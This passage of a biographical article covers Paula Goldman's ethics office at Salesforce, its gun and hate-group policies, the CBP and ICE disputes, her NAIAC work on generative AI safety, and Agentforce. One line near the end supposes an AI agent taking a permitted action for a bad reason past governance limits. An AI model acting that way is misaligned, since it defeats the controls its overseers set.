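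One of these was probably Camping World, whose Gander Outdoors business sold semi-automatic guns and high-capacity magazines. An analyst estimated that the company spent more than $1 million a year on Salesforce's e-commerce software. Switching to other software could cost twice that, because the company would have to move its data, rebuild its systems and retrain its staff, according to the Daily Herald's *How tech giant is wading into fight over Second Amendment*. Camping World did not comment, and Salesforce would not name the customers affected.

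The Daily Herald said such retailers had to choose between selling military-style rifles and using the software. The rule's wording is less strict, since it forbids only using Salesforce to process the sales. A retailer could presumably keep Salesforce for its tents and fishing rods and sell rifles in its stores or through another system. That would be inconvenient but might cost much less than leaving Salesforce altogether.

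Mark Oliva of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade group, called the rule "corporate-policy virtue signaling" and said it discriminated against gun owners, whose rights the Second Amendment protects. His constitutional objection is weak because the amendment limits governments, not software companies. His complaint about a company of Salesforce's size having a "chilling effect" is more serious. A retailer that has built its operations around one supplier cannot easily leave when the supplier changes its terms, even if everything the retailer sells is legal. Waiting for contracts to expire gave retailers time but did not remove the cost of switching.

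Salesforce answered that it had reviewed similar policies in the industry and talked to people inside and outside the company. Shopify, which also sells e-commerce software, had adopted a similar ban the year before. GZ Consulting's *Salesforce Restricts E-commerce Gun Sales* offered the business defense that a company with clearly stated values may attract more customers, investors and staff than it loses. But Salesforce did not announce the policy change, which made it a poor way to signal values or attract anyone. Neither Salesforce's answer nor the business defense addresses whether the rule would reduce gun violence, given that retailers could take their sales elsewhere.

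It is hard to say how much Goldman contributed to the gun rule. The Daily Herald reported that it was unclear whether she had helped to develop it. A year later, Salesforce credited the Office's framework with both the gun rule and a rule that customers may not use its chatbots to mislead people into thinking they are talking to a human. Goldman was running the Office by April 2019, so she probably had some part in the final recommendation on guns, but work on it may have begun before she arrived. Benioff, the chief executive, had also called for a ban on the AR-15 rifle in 2018 and pledged $1 million to the gun-control group March for Our Lives. The rule is therefore weak evidence of whether Goldman's office could persuade him to do something he didn't already favor.

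### Hate groups and the NRA

Salesforce's acceptable use policy also forbids customers from promoting violence, hatred or discrimination. In an undated statement, Salesforce said that the ban had been in place for years and that it identified hate groups using outside sources, including the US hate group list kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization. It also said that it investigated when it learned that a customer might be breaking the policy. Goldman's office was responsible for this kind of rule, but the statement does not mention her, and nothing shows what she personally contributed.

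Because Salesforce uses an outside list, its staff do not have to decide which groups are hateful. But Salesforce still chooses the list, and conservative organizations have long disputed the center's judgments. The policy also fits awkwardly with the idea of making rules only about products, because the list names particular organizations.

In 2022, more than 4,000 employees asked Salesforce to drop the National Rifle Association (NRA) as a customer. They called it "unconscionable" that the NRA could use the software for marketing and fundraising, according to Business Insider's *More than 4,000 Salesforce employees have signed an open letter* (2022). Benioff and his co-chief executive, Bret Taylor, told staff at a meeting that the company would not bar specific customers, according to the blog post *Salesforce to employees*, which cites a recording held by the news site Protocol. Their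 position is consistent if the hate policy is a general rule and the list is only evidence of who has broken it. On that reading, the NRA could stay because it had not broken any rule, and the gun rule covered selling guns online but not raising money to defend gun ownership.

Some employees had lost patience before then. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, one complained internally about Salesforce's work for Republican organizations. The Daily Beast reported that the employee called all the "pretty words" about equality and ethical use "meaningless" if the company would not act to save democracy. Goldman's views on this work and on the NRA are not on record.

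### What happened to the border contract

The most obvious criticism of the Office is that it began with a dispute over one contract and then left that contract in place. In May 2019, almost a year after the letter, the Daily Herald still described CBP as a customer that used Salesforce's technology for border activities and recruiting. The World Economic Forum's case study discusses the letter at length but does not say whether Salesforce later renewed, changed or ended the contract. Principia Advisory's *Pioneering technology, responsibly* says that the consultancy tested the new principles on some of Salesforce's "live business decisions," but not whether the border contract was one of them.

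The Office's framework may explain why Salesforce could act on gun sales but not on its CBP contract. When a retailer sells a rifle online, Salesforce's e-commerce software completes the sale, so the link to any harm is fairly direct. Benioff defended the CBP contract by saying no such link existed. The company's human rights principle also refers to the "direct use" of its technologies, which would allow software for recruiting border agents almost regardless of what the agents later did.

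But Salesforce could have written a general rule here too, forbidding any customer to use its products to separate families or detain children, just as it forbade any customer to use them to sell certain guns. If Benioff was right that CBP was not using the software this way, the rule would have had little effect on Salesforce's business, and employees could have held the company to it. It would not have satisfied RAICES or Fight for the Future, which wanted Salesforce to stop supplying the agency at all.

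Goldman bears only part of the responsibility for this. Benioff had refused to reconsider the contract six months before she started, and he had the final say on her office's recommendations. No public account shows that she reviewed the contract or advised him on it. Harvard Business Review's *The Ethical Dilemma at the Heart of Big Tech Companies* (2019) describes how outside critics push people in such jobs to challenge the core of the business, while inside the company they are under pressure to fit in, so that "moral victories can look like punishment."

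Goldman came closest to a public reply in an interview with Linda Kinstler of Protocol, whose article asked whether anyone would let ethicists save the technology industry's soul. She did not mention the contract in the part that appears in Salesforce's *On Ethics and Ethicists in Today’s Tech Arena* (2020). She returned to her comparison with computer security, which became routine after the viruses of the 1980s, and said that ethics needed norms as well as tools. She said that few of the issues had a clear answer and that much depended on "which values are you holding up highest in your calculus?" That was true of many of the cases her office handled, but the employees who wrote to Benioff had already said which value they would put first, and they complained that the company had not done the same.

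In an interview published in January 2023, Goldman acknowledged that the company would not "get it right all of the time" (Salesforce, 2023). She hoped that consulting employees and outside experts would help it change course more quickly when it was wrong. She gave no example of a decision Salesforce had reversed.

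## Government adviser, AI agents and her present role, 2022 to 2026

In April 2022 Goldman took on a second role when the Commerce Department appointed her to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts that Congress created to advise the President on AI. Axios' *Biden administration takes step forward on AI policy* (2022) called the appointments the administration's "first substantive step to shape U.S. policy on AI." ChatGPT was released more than seven months later. By the time the committee finished its first report, in May 2023, generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, was changing both the committee's work and Goldman's job at Salesforce.

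### What the committee recommended

NAIAC's legal basis is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Under the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the Secretary of Commerce chooses members from companies, universities, civil society groups and federal laboratories. They can advise on almost any AI issue, including competitiveness, jobs, safety and legal responsibility, but the government does not have to follow their advice.

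The US Department of Commerce appointed 27 people nominated by the public. Twelve worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic. Others came from universities, research groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions.

In its first report, the committee asked for a chief AI officer in every federal agency, a council to coordinate technology policy across the government, and easier immigration for foreign AI specialists. It wanted shared computing power and data for researchers who could not afford their own. It also wanted at least three agencies to try out the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which provides the committee's staff support, had written the framework.

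President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI contained some version of each of these. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists them under "Adoptions to Date," which gives the committee too much credit. For example, the order's passage on shared computing refers to the recommendations of a different task force. NAIAC had also proposed an accredited academy, modeled on the military academies, to train digital staff for the government, but the matching passage in the order is only about hiring people faster. The committee also reported that the White House had since carried out its December 2023 recommendation for an AI safety institute at NIST, but NIST had already launched the institute in November.

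President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, though his administration kept the chief AI officers. It is hard to trace any of these recommendations to Goldman in particular, but her contribution is easier to see in the committee's smaller groups.

### The generative AI working group

In June 2023 NIST announced that the committee was rearranging its working groups. Goldman chaired one of the new ones, on generative AI. Her vice chair, David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy at the University of California, San Diego, was the only one of the six members who did not work for a company that sold AI products. The other four were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Ashley Llorens of Microsoft, Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services.

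The group's main publication was NAIAC's *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023), a guide for readers without technical training. Foundation models are the general-purpose models behind tools like ChatGPT. Older models usually did one job, such as predicting which customers would leave. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a huge and mostly unlabeled collection of text or images, and developers then train it further for particular uses. The same model can then summarize a draft law, translate it and help revise it. The group also described how fast the models had grown. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), while the leading models of 2022 had about 500 billion.

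The group wrote that few people considered these models to be artificial general intelligence, partly because they were unreliable at mathematics. That limit did not last, and the group had sensibly noted that the paper reflected its understanding as of August 28, 2023.

The first business use in the paper is marketing, sales and customer service, which is Salesforce's market. Five of the group's six members were company employees, so this may not be a coincidence. But the paper advised readers to consider bias and job disruption alongside the benefits, and it made no formal recommendations, so companies had little to gain from it.

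Two months later the full committee did make recommendations on generative AI systems "away from the frontier," in NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023). The recommendations do not name a working group, though the subject fits Goldman's. Leading companies had promised the White House to test their models and share information about risks, but only for models more powerful than any then available. The committee pointed out that older and smaller models could also help someone make a chemical weapon, expose private information or produce falsehoods in bulk.

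The committee addressed closed and open models separately. A company that keeps control of its model may know the risks from its own tests, but outsiders rarely see the results, so the committee wanted companies to extend their voluntary promises to these models. When a company releases a model openly, anyone can alter it and perhaps remove its safeguards, so there is no single version to test. The people with the most testing experience work at private companies, where legal and technical obstacles make it hard to work on open models. Universities can work on open models more easily but often lack the experience. The committee asked NIST to bring company experts and university researchers together and develop shared test environments.

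Salesforce had signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and its models were smaller than the leading ones. Under the first recommendation, the company would therefore have taken on more commitments, but only if it agreed to them.

### A broad view of AI safety

By May 2024 the committee had heard from more than 70 experts and issued 18 sets of recommendations, according to NAIAC (2024). It no longer listed a working group on generative AI. Goldman and five other members had contributed to NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) on AI safety, which came from a group on safety, trust and rights.

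This paper is the closest of the committee's documents to the way her office worked at Salesforce. It mainly argues that nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone. Some harm comes from technical errors, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin, but a language model can also cause harm without any technical error, for example by writing a convincing phishing email for a criminal. Testers therefore need to study the people and organizations that use a system as well as the system itself. At the time, 86% of evaluations of generative AI covered only what a system could do.

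The six contributors wanted the new safety institute to cover both present harms, such as discrimination, and possible catastrophes, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. They described the evidence for catastrophic risks as "for now, largely speculative," and asked for much more research money. Such a broad definition of safety has a drawback, because an institute with a small staff has to choose what to test first, and the paper doesn't rank the risks.

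### The end of her membership

Goldman's term was three years, and the Secretary of Commerce could have renewed it once. Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer*, a biography updated in February 2026, describes her membership in the past tense. She probably left when her first term ran out in the spring of 2025, but no announcement gives the date.

The committee's last prominent act before then was a report for the incoming Trump administration, which its members approved in draft on January 28, 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). In that draft, NAIAC (2025) proposed a "GI Bill" for AI skills, a national campaign to teach people about AI, and more money for the safety institute. The draft tried hard to please its reader, citing Trump's earlier executive orders throughout. (It also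 said that he had signed the law creating the committee in December 2019. In fact Congress passed that law over his veto on January 1, 2021.)

The committee still exists, at least formally. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings and invited nominations for new members. It no longer named current members and directed readers to request the list by email.

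### New rules for generative AI

As a member of an expert panel for MIT Sloan Management Review, Goldman cast eight votes on how companies should manage AI. The votes are undated, but those on generative AI probably come from 2023. She neither agreed nor disagreed that most companies' responsible AI programs were unprepared for generative tools. She said it was "unclear how ready companies are," because AI was moving from classifying and predicting to creating content. A wrong prediction about which customers will leave wastes a salesperson's time, but a model that writes to those customers can send them something false or offensive under the company's name.

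Salesforce responded in August 2023 with an acceptable use policy for AI, in addition to the general one that contained the gun rule. Customers may not use Salesforce's AI to predict a person's protected characteristics, such as race, or to give people individual advice that would normally come from a licensed professional, such as a lawyer. They also may not use it for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects unless a human makes the final decision.

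Under the last of these rules, a bank could let the software recommend refusing a loan, but an employee would have to make the final decision and consider more than the recommendation. The rule is sensible, but a customer could easily follow it in name only, for example by having one employee approve several hundred recommendations a day. The NAIAC safety paper, to which Goldman contributed, warned that people often miss an AI system's mistakes because they trust it too much. Salesforce would also have trouble finding out how carefully a customer's staff were checking the recommendations.

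Several of Goldman's panel votes were about who should manage responsible AI within a company. She disagreed with tying it to corporate social responsibility, because her team sat "at the heart of our product strategy" and its work was part of the business. She took a middle position on whether one department should manage it all, saying that engineers, lawyers and security staff each had to handle their part but someone had to oversee the whole. She also strongly disagreed that responsible AI holds back innovation, because she thought safeguards build trust and lead to better products. That is often true, but rules that forbid profitable uses do hold some innovation back, and her own office had written such rules.

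Her least convincing answer was on AI tools from outside suppliers. She strongly agreed that responsible AI programs address the risks of these tools effectively, but she explained only why companies should do this and gave no evidence that they did.

### AI agents

The question of outside tools has since become more important for Salesforce. In the fall of 2024 the company launched Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. A business that uses it sets which subjects an agent may deal with, which actions it may take and when it must hand a customer over to a person. People cannot check every message when agents send thousands, so they set the limits in advance and step in for the exceptions. Salesforce calls this keeping a "human at the helm," a phrase Goldman also used in the title of her book's conclusion. It is not clear how much of Agentforce's design came from her office.

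In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) announced an expanded partnership with Anthropic under the name Claudeforce. Its first product lets salespeople work with Salesforce data from inside Claude, Anthropic's AI model, using 37 ready-made skills. Claude can reason about a company's current deals, update its sales records and take other actions. A related product, AIforce, opens a company's Salesforce data and workflows to any AI agent.

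Salesforce promised that its "governance" would go with the data. This matters because Salesforce cannot retrain another company's model if it behaves badly, but it can block an agent's actions. For example, an agent might have permission to change a sales forecast but not to delete a customer's record. Such limits are probably more reliable than instructions to the model, but they cannot catch an agent that takes a permitted action for a bad reason.

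### Her present title and other positions

As of 2026, Goldman is Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer and an executive vice president of product. According to Salesforce's February 2026 biography, she is in charge of the company's framework for making and releasing "trustworthy technology," especially AI and data products. In the older biography on her MIT Sloan panel page, the phrase was "ethical technology that optimizes social benefit." The new wording is narrower and closer to what a customer pays for, though the change may only be a publicist's edit. The 2026 biography does not identify her manager, but her product title suggests that the Office is still in the part of the company that plans products.

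Goldman is on the boards of Capture6, a carbon-removal company, and Rebalance Capital, an investment firm, according to the website for her book about AI at work, *Manage the Machine* (2026). Her honors include a place on Fast Company's AI 20 list and a Leader of the Year award from the Fisher Center for Business Analytics at UC Berkeley.

According to the website, she was also on the steering committee of the World Economic Forum's Responsible Use of Technology project, which produced the 2022 case study of her office. This is another reason to treat the case study as Salesforce's account of itself.

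### "Manage the Machine"

Basic Venture published the 304-page book on September 15, 2026. Goldman traces it to late 2022, when friends began asking her about AI and work, and some sounded afraid. People in boardrooms and the media were talking as if AI would make humans irrelevant. She thought instead that as AI grows more powerful, "human leadership and judgment matter more, not less."

The book is a manual for managers, with chapters on sales, customer service, marketing, hiring, managing people, product design and legal work. It separates tasks that a company can safely delegate to AI from those that people should lead. One of its tests is whether customers welcome AI in a given situation or find it inappropriate. Goldman draws her examples from companies such as Walmart and Nike.

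Two invented cases from customer service show how such a test could work. In the first, a shopper whose parcel is late wants to know where it is and perhaps get a refund. The facts are in the order system, a mistake is easy to correct, and most people would rather get an instant answer than wait for a human. An agent can handle this alone up to a set amount of money. In the second, a woman calls to close her late husband's account. Her request is also simple, and the software could complete it just as fast, but she may find it offensive to deal with a machine, and she may need help she doesn't know to ask for. A manager who considered only technical difficulty would give both requests to the agent.

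The publisher advertises the book with endorsements, which are little evidence of whether its advice works. In one, Benioff, Goldman's chief executive, calls it "an essential guide." In another, Tim O'Reilly, the founder of a technology publishing company, describes it as "deeply reported and grounded in real case studies."

Goldman's central claim may mean that each human decision becomes more important. This is plausible, since a manager who sets the rules for fifty agents affects far more customers than one who supervises ten clerks. The claim may also suggest that people will stay as necessary as before, but this does not follow, because the ten clerks may have lost their jobs.

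### Support jobs at Salesforce

In an interview that CNBC reported in September 2025, Benioff said Salesforce had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of AI agents, "because I need less heads." Salesforce said agents had reduced the number of cases its staff had to handle, so it no longer needed to fill many support jobs when people left. It also said it had moved hundreds of employees into other work, such as sales and professional services.

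Transfers account for only hundreds of the about 4,000 jobs cut, and the explanation does not include how many of the other workers chose to leave. The cut is consistent with Goldman's book, because the remaining 5,000 people presumably handle the harder cases, as she would advise. But it shows that a company can keep humans in charge of its AI and still employ far fewer of them. Readers worried about being among the 4,000 need different advice from managers deciding which tasks to automate.

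### The offer to ICE

The other dispute resembles the one that led Salesforce to create Goldman's office in 2018. In October 2025 The New York Times, citing internal documents, reported that Salesforce had offered its AI to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to help it quickly hire thousands of new officers. In February 2026 WIRED reported that employees were circulating a letter asking Benioff to denounce ICE's recent conduct and bar the agency from using Salesforce's software.

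The border agency CBP had also bought Salesforce products in 2018 partly for recruiting. The 2023 AI policy would probably not prevent a similar sale to ICE, as long as a person there made each final hiring decision. The policy restricts how a customer uses the AI, but the employees objected to what the officers would do once hired.

Any advice Goldman's office gave about the offer is not public. In 2024, she and her colleagues wrote in the NAIAC safety paper that an AI system can be unsafe even when it makes no technical error, because of what people and institutions do with it. By that standard, Salesforce would have to consider what the agency is hiring people to do as well as whether the software treats applicants fairly.
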